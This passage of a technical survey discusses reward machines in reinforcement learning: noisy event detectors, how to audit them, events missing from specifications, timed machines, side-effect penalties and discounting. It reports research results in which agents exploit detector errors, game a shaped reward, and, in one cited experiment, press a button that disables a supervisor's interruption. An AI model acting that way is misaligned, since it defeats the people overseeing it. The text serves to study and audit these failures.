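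Two further tests used images of partly hidden environments. In one, a car with only a forward-facing camera must go through an intersection with a traffic light to fetch a package. In the other, a cleaning robot must make sure that three kitchen chores are done, each of which has a one-in-three chance of already being done at the start.

| Method | Gold mining | Traffic light | Kitchen |
|---|---|---|---|
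| Thresholding | digs in the pyrite cell and leaves | reverses through red lights | does the chores |
| Independent updating | digs repeatedly in one cell | waits for green | stays outside |
| Temporal dependency modelling | digs in several cells | waits for green | does the chores |

The car reverses because it can't detect the light behind it. The probability that the light is red is below one half, so thresholding never registers a violation. The robot outside the kitchen makes the same mistake as the miner. After t steps, it assigns probability 1 − (2/3)ᵗ to each chore having been done at some point. This reaches 98% after ten steps, so the robot has no reason to go in.

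Averaged over eight runs, an agent using temporal dependency modelling performed about as well as one given the true machine state. But the method needs a lot of labelled data. For each image or robotics environment, it was trained on 2,000 episodes (between 103,000 and 3.7 million steps) labelled with the true events and machine states. The trained network also works for only one machine, and Li and colleagues warn that it could do poorly on transitions that rarely appear in the data.

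### Random errors in the labels

In *Assessing the Robustness of Intelligence-Driven Reinforcement Learning*, Nodari and Cerutti (2023) measured how agents trained with perfect labels perform when the labels are faulty. They trained ten agents in each of two grid environments until every episode succeeded. They then ran each agent for 1,000 episodes, corrupting the label at each step with a fixed probability by removing one event or replacing it with a random one.

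In CookieWorld, the agent presses a button that makes a cookie appear in one of two rooms, then has to find it. In SymbolWorld, a symbol at the start, sometimes with an arrow, indicates which object the agent has to reach.

| Chance of corrupting each label | CookieWorld successes | SymbolWorld successes |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 100% |
| 1% | 98.3% | 99.9% |
| 10% | 84.2% | 99.3% |
| 30% | 61.4% | 96.6% |
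| 50% | 45.2% | 92.9% |

Most single errors did not cause an episode to fail. A successful CookieWorld episode takes about 36 steps, so with a 1% chance of error per step, about 30% of episodes would contain an error, yet fewer than 2% failed.

Failures were worse in SymbolWorld than in CookieWorld, although SymbolWorld looks safer. Agents that failed in SymbolWorld always went to a wrong object and received −1, while those that failed in CookieWorld ran out of time. In SymbolWorld, one false label at the start can send the machine into the branch for a different goal, and it stays there even if every later label is correct. Random noise rarely corrupts that first label, but an attacker could target it.

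### Learning a machine from noisy labels

Those agents had correct machines. Prob-IRM, which Parac and colleagues published in October 2026, has to learn the machine itself from noisy labels.

Their sensor model shows how misleading a sensor's accuracy can be when events are rare. Suppose a coffee sensor is right 99% of the time, whether or not there is coffee, and 2 of 108 squares have coffee. Visiting every square once produces on average 2 × 0.99 = 1.98 true alarms and 106 × 0.01 = 1.06 false ones, so only about 65% of alarms are correct.

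Prob-IRM records a probability for each event at each step and learns in three stages.

1. It draws ten possible label traces from each recorded episode, deciding each event at random according to its probability.
2. A logic-based learning program looks for the machine with the lowest sum of size and penalties, where each trace that the machine gets wrong adds a penalty. Traces that come up often carry larger penalties, so the program can sacrifice unlikely ones.
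3. When an episode ends, the software compares the final belief about the machine state with the real outcome: success, failure or neither. If the average mismatch grows too large, it learns a new machine.

The agent's basic reward is the rise in its belief that the task is complete, minus the rise in its belief that the task has failed. Detector errors therefore affect the reward as well as these beliefs.

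Parac and colleagues tested three noise levels, at which 100%, 90% or 80% of detections were correct. Even the 80% level requires an accurate sensor. Because only two of the 108 squares have coffee, a coffee sensor must be about 99.5% accurate for 80% of its detections to be correct. In the main tests, only the sensor for the task's first event was noisy, except when the agent could fetch coffee and mail in either order, in which case both of those sensors were noisy.

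Under these conditions, Prob-IRM learned to deliver coffee, and coffee with mail, about as well as agents that had a handwritten machine. It also solved three tasks in a continuous environment with moving coloured balls. On a task with four locations to visit in order, it did well at 100% and 90% but worse at 80%, because of one difficult set of maps. An earlier method that trusted every label did well on the office tasks without noise but much worse with noise. Prob-IRM also found longer tasks harder, and at 80% its performance fell sharply once there were five locations, because error-free recordings became too rare to learn from.

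When all three sensors in the coffee task were noisy, the learned machine did better than the handwritten one. With the handwritten machine, belief in the "task complete" state grew a little at every step, which could end the episode too early. The learned machine slowed this growth. This complicates an audit because a reader who knows only the task might mistake a useful adaptation to the sensors for an error.

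In another test, trained classifiers replaced the simulated sensors. Their average F1 score was 0.94 for coffee, 0.72 for the office and 0.59 for decorations, so the detector needed to prevent damage performed worst. Neither Prob-IRM nor the handwritten machine reached the best possible performance.

Prob-IRM updates its beliefs as if each reading were independent, and Parac and colleagues acknowledge that this overcounts repeated readings. In their example, an agent pushes against a wall, stays on the same square and keeps getting the same reading. Its belief that it has coffee rises from 65% to 88% to 96%. They report little practical effect in their experiments, but their main sensors had fixed error rates that didn't depend on what was in front of them. A camera that mistakes one particular cup for coffee may do so every time, and an agent could exploit that error.

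The method also assumes that someone always knows for certain whether an episode ended in success or failure. If the office is reachable only through the coffee area, the method learns a machine that omits coffee, because no recording shows that coffee matters. It could also alternate forever between two imperfect machines, though this is unlikely in practice.

### Detecting events in images

RM-VLM, the system by Parac, Ardon and colleagues, uses a vision-language model, an AI model that answers questions about images, as the labelling function. In two of its three environments, the model (Gemma-4-31B) gets a description of the scene, one example image where the event is true and one where it is false, and then frames from an episode. For each frame, it answers a question such as "Is the drawer open?" In the third environment, it identifies the frame in which each object disappears, which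 shows when the agent picked it up. A small neural network then learns to imitate the answers, because running the large model at every step would use too many resources.

An event detector's precision is the share of its detections that are right, and its recall is the share of real events that it detects. In a simple grid world, overall precision was 94.5% and recall was 98.9%. In a 3D room where the agent picks up objects, precision was 99.0% and recall was 97.0%. The results for a robot arm varied widely.

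| Event | Frames where it is true | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drawer unlocked | 51.8% | 98.7% | 98.0% |
| Window unlocked | 54.5% | 98.4% | 96.2% |
| Cube in drawer | 17.0% | 97.8% | 98.4% |
| Drawer open | 31.9% | 56.3% | 90.1% |
| Window fully open | 36.1% | 42.8% | 40.3% |

The model was good at recognising the red handle that shows a drawer or window is locked, but much worse at judging whether something had slid open. Its answers about the window were right on 59% of frames, while answering "no" every time would have been right on 64%. This weakness is not visible in the average accuracy over all five events, which was 85.7%.

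In the grid world, the small network corrected most of the large model's errors, and its precision and recall were close to 100%. For the window, it was slightly less accurate than the large model. Training on many examples probably averages out scattered errors but reproduces systematic ones.

To limit the effect of detector errors, RM-VLM updates its belief about the machine's current state using each detector's measured error rates and a list of which events can occur together. In the grid world of coloured shapes, a reading of "red" without a shape must be an error. In a worked example, RM-VLM still assigns 94% probability to the starting state after a reading of "red" alone, but assigns 84% to the finished state after "red" with "circle".

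The improved belief helped considerably with the robot arm. Agents that took every label as correct opened both the drawer and the window 59% of the time. Agents with the improved belief did so 98% of the time, the same as agents with perfect labels. When the task was to close and lock them, the success rates were 16% for agents that took every label as correct, 53% with the improved belief and 97% with perfect labels. A different learning algorithm raised the 53% to 92% with the same detectors, so the harm from detector errors depends on more than how often they occur.

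Parac, Ardon and colleagues also added random errors to perfect labels in the grid world. The task was to visit six objects in an order set by their colours.

| Chance of flipping each event at each step | Labels taken as correct | Independent updating | Improved belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 84% | 74% | 91% |
| 2% | 55% | 0% | 79% |
| 5% | 16% | 0% | 52% |

A 2% error rate for each event corrupted the machine state in 46% of episodes when the agent treated the detectors' labels as correct. The improved belief also depends on knowing the error rate. When the true rate was 5%, assuming a rate of 10% reduced success from 52% to zero, while assuming 2.5% did no harm.

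The language model's event lists covered everything the tasks required in every run, and nearly all of its machines matched the expert's. But the agents trained with expert-written machines and events, so their success rates reflect how well the image detectors worked, not how well the whole automatic process would work.

The agents also had little opportunity to exploit the detectors. The robot-arm agents learned from a fixed set of recordings, so they couldn't search for scenes that the model misclassified. Only the grid-world agents learned by acting, and their detector was almost perfect. A harder test would let an agent explore while rewarding it according to the window detector.

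### What a detector audit would measure

An auditor should begin with the precision and recall for each event separately, and compare them with how often the event is true. The decoration and window detectors show why an average isn't enough. The auditor should also convert the error rates from steps to episodes. If errors are independent, a detector that gives a false alarm on one step in 1,000 will give at least one in 39% of 500-step episodes.

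A detector's errors often aren't independent, so the auditor should measure both the overall rate of false readings and how likely a second false reading is when the agent stays where it got the first. If the second figure is much higher, repeated readings from the same place add little evidence, and any method that treats them as independent will be overconfident.

The choice of test cases matters most when the detector feeds the reward. Suppose a coffee detector is right on 107 of 108 squares but mistakes an empty brown cup on the remaining square for coffee. An auditor who tests every square will report 99% accuracy. If the cup is closer to the office than the real coffee, the trained agent will go to it in every episode, and every coffee detection in those episodes will be false. The auditor therefore needs the error rate on the states that the trained agent visits, which can't be measured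 before the agent is trained. Retraining the agent can change that rate even if the detector stays the same.

An agent can also avoid situations where a detector is unreliable. In another test by Li and colleagues, a robot car had to touch a pillar of a named colour. On runs by a random policy, thresholding and independent updating estimated the machine state less accurately than temporal dependency modelling, but agents trained with any of the three methods learned the task. The detectors were least certain at the edge of a pillar's range, and the agents could drive closer. The agents gained nothing from a false detection because their training rewards were correct.

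Errors also differ in their consequences, so the auditor should check detectors most carefully where a false label would cause a transition that can't be undone, a large reward or a move into the wrong branch of the task. The machine's diagram shows where these places are.

An auditor needs a way to check the detector's output without relying on the detector itself, such as a person watching video or a separate sensor, and enough cases to estimate its error rate. If n independent checks find no errors, the auditor can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 3/n. Showing that a detector gives a false alarm less than once in 1,000 steps therefore takes about 3,000 independent checks with no false alarms. Consecutive video frames of the same cup are not independent, so 3,000 of them would count as little more than one check.

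## What the agent does between events

Even with perfect detectors, a label trace records only the events somebody chose to name, and an agent may take dozens of steps between two of them. Bacchiani (2026), in *Satisfaction Is Not Explanation*, points out that a formal specification can refer to the environment only through labels. The audit argument therefore has to assume that everything that matters is a named event.

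### Same events, same reward

A short proof shows what follows if the premise is false. Suppose two trajectories (sequences of environment states and actions) produce the same label trace, L₁, L₂, …, Lₙ.

1. A simple reward machine starts in u₀ on both trajectories.
2. Suppose it is in the same state u on both after t labels. Its next state is then δᵤ(u, Lₜ₊₁) and its next reward is δᵣ(u, Lₜ₊₁) on both, because these functions take no other input.
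3. By induction, the machine passes through the same states and gives the same rewards at the same steps on both.

Reading a simple machine or running a model checker on it can reveal only facts about labels, machine states and rewards. These are identical on the two trajectories, so no check on the machine can accept one and reject the other. Both trajectories also earn the same discounted total, so training on the reward does not favor either one.

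### Coffee delivery without the decoration event

The following map is a small corner of the office.

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upper row | | | decoration | office |
| Lower row | start | coffee | | |

The agent can deliver the coffee in four moves. On the lower route, it goes right three times and then up. On the upper route, it goes right, up, right and right, and breaks the decoration on the third move. With one label per move, the original machine receives these traces:

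- lower route: ⟨{coffee}, { }, { }, {office}⟩
- upper route: ⟨{coffee}, { }, {decoration}⟩, where the episode ends

Now suppose the designer never thought of decorations, so the event does not exist. Both routes then produce

⟨{coffee}, { }, { }, {office}⟩

and both earn a reward of 1 on the fourth move, worth 0.729 at the start with a discount factor of 0.9.

The machine without the decoration event is easier to read. It has four arrows instead of six, and the condition on each is a single word or its negation. It has no unreachable states, conflicting guards or positive loops, and it never gives a reward before the agent has fetched coffee, so it passes every check that an auditor can still write. But the auditor can't check the rule about broken decorations, because writing that rule requires a decoration event.

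An auditor who suspects the omission can easily expose it by adding "decoration" to the events that the model checker considers and leaving the machine unchanged. No guard depends on the new event, so the search soon finds a violation such as ⟨{coffee}, { }, {decoration}, {office}⟩. The auditor has to think of decorations first, but doesn't need a detector or a trained agent.

Parac and colleagues define a task with a condition that seems to rule the problem out. The labelling function must preserve enough information for the label trace to determine the reward and when the episode ends. The smaller machine meets this condition for its own rewards, as any simple machine does. It fails only for the reward the designer would have wanted, which nobody has written down.

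### How the agent chooses a route

The discount factor makes faster deliveries worth more. If the safe route on this map took six moves instead of four, it would be worth only 0.9⁵, or about 0.59, so a well-trained agent would break the decoration every time. With a discount factor of 1, which the definition allows, even speed would not affect the reward, and a delivery on the thousandth move would earn as much as one on the fourth.

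*Online Learning of Non-Markovian Reward Models* (Rens, Raskin and colleagues, 2020) builds this uniformity into its version of the machine. Every step without a named event is labelled "null", leaves the machine state unchanged and earns a fixed reward c. In the paper's treasure-hunting example, the agent earns 10 for obtaining a map, 70 for hiring a guide, 95 for reaching the treasure, 180 for selling it, and c for every blank square on the way. A negative c makes the agent hurry and a positive c can make it dawdle, but c gives it no reason to choose one blank square over another.

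When the reward doesn't favor one action over another, the learning algorithm determines which one the agent takes. The map above has a third four-move route, which also crosses the decoration. An agent that chose at random whenever two moves were equally good would break the decoration three times out of four. Another agent might always choose "right" over "up" in a tie because of the order in which its software lists the actions, and it would never break the decoration.

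Bacchiani's experiments include such a choice. An agent crosses a grid of ice to a goal, and if it steps on the "act" square, it must later visit the "reset" square. One eight-move route uses both squares and another avoids "act". Bacchiani trained 50 agents with a reward for satisfying the rules at the end of the episode, and another 50 with a shaped version that has the same optimal policies. Compared with equally successful agents, those with the plain reward avoided "act" 24 percentage points more often on average, and those with the shaped reward avoided it about 17 points less often. If nobody had named the two squares, both routes would have had the same label trace, and nothing in the machine would have shown that the choice of training method mattered.

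A learning algorithm can also introduce biases that are not in the reward machine. Toro Icarte and colleagues tested a hierarchical method that learns a separate skill for each arrow of the machine, with a bonus for completing the arrow quickly. In the office, it goes to the nearest coffee even when another coffee square would make the whole trip shorter. On the cheetah-like robot, it runs at full speed up to each turning point, overshoots, and completes about six laps. The method that completed nine laps used the same reward machine but learned to slow down before turning.

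These differences make it hard to tell from trained agents whether an event is needed. Bacchiani proves that it can be misleading to delete the event, retrain and see whether the agent starts breaking things. A policy that is certain to satisfy the stricter rule is also optimal for a reward based on the looser one. The lower route, for example, is optimal with or without the decoration event. A retrained agent that still takes it may have chosen it by luck, and one that switches to the upper route may only have chosen differently between two equally rewarded routes.

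### Reward functions inside machine states

The proof above covers only simple machines. In a general machine, the reward function inside each state can also reward or penalise what the agent does between events.

The cheetah-like robot's reward machine gives 1,000 for each lap and subtracts a penalty for large forces at every step. Two runs that reach the turning points at the same steps have the same label trace and pass through the same machine states. But if the robot jerks its legs in one run and moves smoothly in the other, the rewards differ.

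This solves the problem for training but not for reading. In the diagram for a second task with this robot, Toro Icarte and colleagues write the control penalty as "CP". The label would be the same if the penalty were ten times as large or applied to a different quantity. A designer could likewise protect the decorations without naming an event, by giving both working states a function that subtracts 1 on certain squares. An auditor would then have to read that function as well as the diagram.

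### Why designers leave conduct open

A reward machine is meant to leave out what the agent does between events. If it specified every step, it would be a plan, and the designer would need to know the map to write it. If the office were five squares across and five squares up from the coffee in an open room, there would be 252 shortest routes between them, all with the same label trace. The designer doesn't have to choose among these routes, and the same small machine works if the walls are different.

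The agent may also find a better behavior than the designer would have specified. The cheetah-like robot learned to brake before a turning point without being told to. If the designer had rewarded an event for "running at full speed", the robot might well not have learned this.

This is a good defence when the differences between routes don't matter to anyone. Whether they matter depends on the building and the people in it, so reading the machine more carefully can't settle it. Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen, Toro Icarte and McIlraith, three of whom helped to introduce reward machines, discuss this worry in *Be Considerate* (2021). They quote an earlier warning that an objective focused on one aspect of a large environment may implicitly express indifference to the others. The proof makes this precise for a simple reward machine by showing that no change in conduct affects the reward if it leaves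 the label trace the same.

### Choosing and adding events

Language models now choose the events in some systems, and their instructions can favour short lists. In RM-VLM, Parac, Ardon and colleagues tell the model to include only events necessary for representing the tasks, and to describe only actions or conditions that the tasks mention directly. For repeating tasks, they also tell it not to add failure states unless the task description mentions something to avoid. These instructions are sensible for getting a compact, correct machine, but a user who asks for "coffee delivered to the office" will probably get one without a decoration event, because the request doesn't mention decorations.

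Adding an event works well once somebody has thought of it. Bacchiani trained agents in a small test world where a supervisor sometimes interrupts the agent, and the agent can press a button that disables the interruption. When trained with only the task's own reward, 47 of 50 agents pressed the button, but none did when the rewards were based on the rule "reach the goal and never press the button". The agents trained on that rule reached the goal in half of their episodes, the most possible without pressing the button.

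Each extra event doubles the number of possible labels. The full office task has eight events, for coffee, mail, the office, decorations and four marked locations, so restoring the decoration event raises the number of possible labels from 2⁷ = 128 to 2⁸ = 256. But only nine of these labels can occur in the original map, because each marked square has a single mark.

Building the detector and measuring its errors probably takes more work. Parac, Ardon and colleagues needed about 70 hours of GPU time to label five events in their robot-arm recordings. The designer also has to add the event to every guard that should depend on it, and one of these conditions is easy to leave out, as the 2018 coffee machine shows.

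A designer can also leave the reward unchanged and impose explicit constraints, using a monitor that blocks forbidden actions. The monitor also works from labels, so it can't protect a decoration that has no event. Constraints can also reduce task performance. In Bacchiani's water-tank example, the controller must keep the water level within limits and must not switch the valve back too soon after opening or closing it. The policy that earns the most task reward breaks these rules, while agents trained to follow them almost always do but earn less. A machine with events only for overflow and underflow couldn't distinguish rapid switching from steady control, even if the switching wore out the valve.

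The indistinguishability proof also suggests a way to look for missing events. An auditor could record many runs in a simulator, group them by label trace, and show people pairs from the same group that differ most in other respects. If anyone objects to one run and not the other, the machine needs another event. The auditor could start with runs by an untrained agent, although these may not include the shortcuts a trained agent would find.

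### Deadlines and separate clocks

An ordinary reward machine can enforce a time limit only by using its states to count steps. Ending the coffee task after 50 steps requires a copy of each of the two working states for every step, or up to 100 states in all.

*About Time* (Roy, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) adds clocks instead. A guard in its timed reward machines can require, for example, that a clock reads at most 14, and each machine state can set a penalty for waiting. In one example, two runs have the same moves and the same labels in the same order, but the first waits for a step in a place where the penalty is 1 and the second in a place where it is 4. Their discounted total rewards are 6.4 and 5.1. An ordinary reward machine that received only the sequence of labels would have given both runs the same reward.

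The diagram stays small even as the number of situations it covers grows. In Roy and colleagues' taxi task, the machine has two clocks, and the largest number in any guard is 14. They treat all readings above 14 as one value, so each clock has 16 possible values, and each machine state can occur with up to 16 × 16 = 256 combinations of readings. The agent also has to learn how long to wait before each action. Part of the difference between the two runs comes from a cost function over environment states, which an auditor would have to read separately.

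In *Reward Machines for Signal Temporal Logic*, Bozkurt, Zhang and Motai (2026) replace yes-or-no events with measured quantities, so a rule can require the robot to stay a metre away from a vase for the next ten seconds. They show that any policy with the maximum total reward of 1 satisfies the rule with probability 1. But their machines can be in several states at once, each with its own clock reading, and some transitions are random. A reader can no longer follow a single active state from arrow to arrow, which was much of the appeal of the coffee machine. The rules are also written in signal temporal logic, which the capture-the-flag players found hard to judge.

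The ordinary reward machines described so far all receive one label per step. *Regular Clocks for Temporal Task Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* (De Giacomo, Favorito and Patrizi, 2024) adds a second automaton, the clock machine, which determines at which steps the reward machine receives a label. If a task depends only on every second step, the clock machine keeps track of odd and even steps, so the reward machine can stay simple.

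An algorithm then combines the two machines into one in polynomial time. Each state of the result is a pair, and the reward half moves only when the clock ticks. De Giacomo and colleagues concede that the combined machine is "less intuitive". In one of their examples, the task is "next p", meaning that p must be true at the second tick, and the clock ticks whenever q is true. Without a separate clock, the same requirement becomes

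(not q) until (q and next((not q) until (p and q))).

This formula contains "until" twice, and many students and some researchers misread formulas that contain it once.

Keeping the clock separate makes the reward machine easier to read, but an auditor has to read the clock machine too, because it can keep an event from reaching the reward machine. Suppose the clock ticks only on the coffee and office squares. The upper route's labels are {coffee}, { }, {decoration} and {office}, but the reward machine receives only {coffee} and {office}. The original six-arrow machine then gives a reward of 1 for a delivery that broke the decoration, even though it has arrows for decorations.

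### Penalties for unlisted side effects

Some researchers try to discourage side effects without listing them. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020) starts from the idea that side effects matter because people may want the agent to do other things later in the same environment. It adds a reward for remaining able to do a range of possible future tasks. Rewarding reversible actions instead doesn't work when the task requires an irreversible one, such as breaking eggs for an omelette.

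*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) describes two related penalties. Relative reachability penalises an agent for making states harder to reach. Attainable utility preservation penalises it for changing how well it could pursue a set of other goals, on the theory that an action with large effects on many goals probably affects the one people care about. The paper extends attainable utility preservation and adjusts the strength of the penalty as the agent runs, with a guarantee on how often violations occur.

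Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues consider other people's goals instead of the agent's own abilities. When the episode ends in state s′, the agent receives

α₁ × (its ordinary reward) + γ × α₂ × (the expected future return of others from s′),

where α₁ and α₂ set how much weight it gives to itself and to others. Suppose both weights are 1, γ is 0.9, and the next person in the office can expect a return of 0.5 if the decoration is intact and 0 if it is broken. The last step of the lower route then earns 1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 1.45, and that of the upper route earns 1. The agent now has a reason to take the lower route, even though no event for decorations exists.

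The method needs an estimate of what other people will want, and an environment state that records whether the decoration is broken. It can also give the agent an incentive never to finish if the others' expected return is negative. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues prove that this can't happen under certain conditions, such as when every ordinary step gives a negative reward and there is no discounting.

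Because these penalties depend on the environment state rather than the label trace, they can cover a wet carpet that nobody listed, but they don't appear among the events and arrows of a reward machine. Two agents with identical diagrams could therefore take different routes if only one was trained with such a penalty.

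## Whether a trained agent does what a correct machine asks

An agent trained on the reward machine for the coffee task may still break decorations, even if the machine is correct, its detectors never fail and every fact that matters has an event. The policy that earns the most reward may not be the one most likely to complete the task, and training may not find the policy that earns the most reward. The guarantee of conformity on Alechina and Logan's slide holds only if neither problem occurs.

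### A riskier route can earn more

An agent that has picked up coffee can take two routes to the office. The short route takes 10 steps but passes close to a decoration, which the agent breaks one time in ten. The safe route takes 30 steps and always succeeds. The agent delivers the coffee on the step after it finishes either route and receives a reward of 1.

| Discount factor | Value of the short route | Value of the safe route |
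|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.9 × 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.81 | 0.99³⁰ ≈ 0.74 |
| 0.999 | 0.9 × 0.999¹⁰ ≈ 0.89 | 0.999³⁰ ≈ 0.97 |

At a discount factor γ of 0.99, the best policy breaks a decoration in 10% of episodes, although another policy never breaks one. The safe policy becomes the better one when γ exceeds about 0.9947, where γ²⁰ = 0.9, but that threshold applies only to this map. If the safe route took 300 steps, the short route would have the higher discounted return even at γ = 0.999, 0.89 against 0.74. The reward machine is the same in every case, so nobody can tell from its diagram which route has the higher return.

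Alechina and Logan made the narrower claim that any optimal policy satisfies the formula if the formula can be satisfied. This is true when each action always has the same outcome in a given state, because only a policy that completes the task receives any reward. The claim can fail, as it does here, when outcomes are random and rewards are discounted.

### Tasks with and without a deadline

Alur, Bansal and colleagues (2021) prove in *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* that changing the machine or raising the discount factor cannot remove the problem in every environment, even for the simple task "eventually reach the goal". For any reward machine and any discount factor below 1, there are transition probabilities under which the best policy for the reward is not the one most likely to reach the goal.

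The proof uses an agent with two actions. One usually reaches the goal at once but has a small chance of leading to a dead end. The other leads to a waiting state, from which the agent has a small probability of reaching the goal at each step. Waiting eventually succeeds with probability 1, so it is the right choice. But if the wait is long enough, its early steps look exactly like those of an agent that never reaches the goal, and a discounted total depends almost entirely on early steps. At a discount factor of 0.99, everything after step 1,000 can contribute less than 0.005% of the largest possible total. The proof doesn't rely on the machine being finite, so a reward with unlimited memory would fail too.

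*Specification-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, a tutorial by Jothimurugan, Bansal and colleagues (2025), gives a similar example. The agent can choose an action that has a 50% chance of reaching the goal and leaves it unable to get there if it fails, or one that always reaches the goal eventually but may take a long time. It receives a reward of 1 for every step it spends at the goal. By the tutorial's formulas, if the slow action has a 0.1% chance of arriving at each step and the discount factor is 0.99, the policy that always succeeds receives only 18% as much discounted reward as the one that fails half the time.

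A deadline of H steps removes the difficulty, because the reward function can give its only reward at step H, 1 for success and 0 for failure. Discounting then shrinks every success by the same factor, so the policy with the highest reward is also the most reliable. But unless the environment state shows the time, the reward machine needs extra states to count steps, which makes the faithful machine much harder to read than the unfaithful one.

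Another remedy is to stop discounting. Balakrishnan, Jakšić and colleagues, in *Model-free Reinforcement Learning for Spatiotemporal Tasks using Symbolic Automata*, consider episodes of limited length in which the only reward is a constant d for completing the task. The expected total is then

d × (probability of completing the task).

This holds for every policy, not just the best one, so any increase in expected reward during training is also an increase in reliability.

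### Tasks that never end

Some tasks, such as patrolling, have no final step to reward. They are usually specified with an automaton in which certain arrows must be followed infinitely often. Hahn, Perez and colleagues (2018) show in *Omega-Regular Objectives in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* that giving a reward of 1 each time one of these arrows is followed can favor a policy that is less likely to satisfy the task. Suppose one policy follows such an arrow every ten steps in every run, while another follows one at every step in half of its runs and never in the rest. The first policy always satisfies the task but earns an average of 0.1 per step, while the second satisfies it in only half of its runs and earns an average of 0.5.

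They also give a counterexample to an earlier translation that adds penalties. A robot on a 2 × 2 grid must settle in either of two good squares and never enter a bad one. Moving once and then resting always works. But the earlier translation creates a separate reward for each good square, and the designer must choose one reward to train on. If the robot lands on the other good square, it moves again to try to reach the rewarded one. If each move is equally likely to go in either of two directions, the best policy for either reward ends in the bad square one time in three.

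In Hahn and colleagues' own translation, each time the agent follows a required arrow, the episode has a small probability, 1 − ζ, of ending, and the agent is rewarded only if the episode ends this way. An agent that keeps following these arrows is certain to collect the reward eventually, so how often it follows them no longer matters. Hahn and colleagues prove that for every ζ above some threshold, the policy with the highest expected reward is also the most likely to satisfy the task. The threshold depends on the environment's transition probabilities, which the learner doesn't know. If some policy satisfies the task with certainty, any ζ between 0 and 1 works.

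Hahn and colleagues built a tool for these experiments that offers several such translations. *Mungojerrie* (2021), a later paper about the tool, warns that one of them may lead to sub-optimal policies, so an auditor should find out which translation produced the machine being audited.

Other researchers replace the discounted total with the average reward per step over an infinite run. For "eventually reach the goal", a machine can give 0 until the agent arrives and 1 at every step afterwards. The long-run average is then 1 for a successful run and 0 for a failed one, so its expected value is the probability of success. Alur and colleagues prove that this method also works for "always avoid" rules, but that no machine whose only input is labels can faithfully express "visit again and again" in every environment.

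*Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* (2024) closes this gap with machines that read environment states and actions directly. They can faithfully express any temporal logic formula, but the designer has to build each one for a particular set of environment states, and a reader would need to know what those states represent to understand the machine's transitions.

*Translating Omega-Regular Specifications to Average Objectives for Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, by Kazemi, Perez and colleagues, uses average rewards for tasks that no finite stretch of behaviour can ruin, in environments where the agent can get from any state to any other. Endless patrolling qualifies, but "never break a decoration" doesn't, because a single step can violate it permanently. For the tasks that qualify, *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives*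 (2025) proves that a form of Q-learning converges to a policy with the highest probability of success if one constant is set suitably.

### Changing the rule to fit the reward

*Policy Synthesis and Reinforcement Learning for Discounted LTL* (Alur, Bastani and colleagues, 2023) discounts the logic instead of making the reward match it. "Eventually p" has the value λⁿ if p first becomes true at step n, and "always q" has the value 1 − λᵐ if q first fails at step m. If every operator in a formula uses the same discount factor λ, a reward machine can express the formula's value exactly.

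This settles the two-route example by changing what counts as success. With λ = 0.99, the short route is worth 0.81 and the safe one 0.74 under both the logic and the reward, so taking the risky short route is now correct, even though it is not the most reliable way to deliver.

Combinations of rules can also behave unexpectedly. The value of "p and q" is the smaller of the values of p and q. Suppose a robot must eventually deliver coffee and always leave the decorations intact. If it delivers the coffee at step 20, the first rule is worth 0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.82. If it then breaks a decoration at step 200, the second rule is still worth 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.87. The combined value stays at 0.82, so the breakage carries no penalty, which a reader would hardly expect from the word "always".

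### Rewards for partial progress

Faithful rewards are often sparse, and an agent may explore for a long time before receiving one. Designers therefore add rewards for intermediate steps, as the language models in ARM-FM do. These extra rewards can change which policy is best unless they are added through potential shaping, which Balakrishnan and colleagues use to speed up training.

*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) gives a small example with three states. The agent usually waits a long time in a common state, then reaches an intermediate state with a reward of −1 per step. From there it can go to a goal with reward M, after which it returns to the common state. Suppose M is 20, the wait averages 100 steps, and a designer changes the intermediate state's reward from −1 to M/20, or 1. Completing the cycle now earns 21 every 102 steps, or about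 0.21 per step, while staying in the intermediate state earns 1 per step. The best policy for this reward never reaches the goal again, and it is the worst possible policy under the true reward.

### What training guarantees

Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, can store an estimate of future reward for every action in every state. With a reward machine, each state is a pair (s, u), so an office with 108 squares, two working machine states and four moves needs a table of 108 × 2 × 4 = 864 estimates. With discounted rewards and a finite table like this one, Q-learning converges to the best policy in the limit if it keeps trying every action in every state and shrinks its updates at a suitable rate.

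A guarantee that holds only "in the limit" is weak for an auditor, because every real training run stops. A probably approximately correct (PAC) guarantee is stronger, because it limits in advance how much experience an algorithm needs to find a nearly optimal policy with high probability. Algorithms with PAC guarantees exist for discounted rewards in finite environments and for tasks with a deadline. Jothimurugan and colleagues explain that none can exist for tasks without a deadline.

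This is because tiny probabilities matter over unlimited time. Suppose one of two actions is safe and the other has a one-in-a-million chance of breaking something each time. An agent that always chooses the second will eventually break something, but it could try both actions 100,000 times without noticing a difference. If the chance could be arbitrarily small, no fixed number of trials would be enough to reliably tell the actions apart. With a deadline of 1,000 steps, always choosing the second action adds only about 0.1 percentage points to the risk, so a nearly optimal policy can include it.

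The proof that learning converges when estimates are stored in a table doesn't apply to neural networks. Table entries can be changed one at a time, but correcting a network's estimate for one state also alters its estimates for others, because they share weights. In some small problems, this makes the estimates grow without limit. Neural networks often learn well in practice, but an auditor can't infer from the algorithm alone that a particular network has found the best policy.

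Making the reward more faithful can also make learning harder. A discount factor close to 1 favours the safe route in the coffee example, but Kazemi and colleagues point out that it slows convergence and causes instability.

In an experiment by Hahn and colleagues, Q-learning failed to learn the optimal choice when ζ was low. The agent chooses between two chains of states. The first passes many of the required arrows but ends in failure, while the second passes none at first but leads to lasting success. The second is optimal for every ζ. But if the first chain has 20 such arrows and ζ is 0.5, the agent collects the reward there with probability 1 − 0.5²⁰, or 99.9999%. After 20,000 episodes at low ζ, Q-learning assigned the two choices equal value, and its policy succeeded only half the time. At higher ζ, it learned to choose the second chain.

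### Computing what a trained policy does

In a behaviour audit, software can combine the environment, the policy and the reward machine if the auditor has a model of the environment that includes its probabilities.

1. It starts from the pair (s₀, u₀), the initial environment state and machine state.
2. It runs the policy to find which action it takes there.
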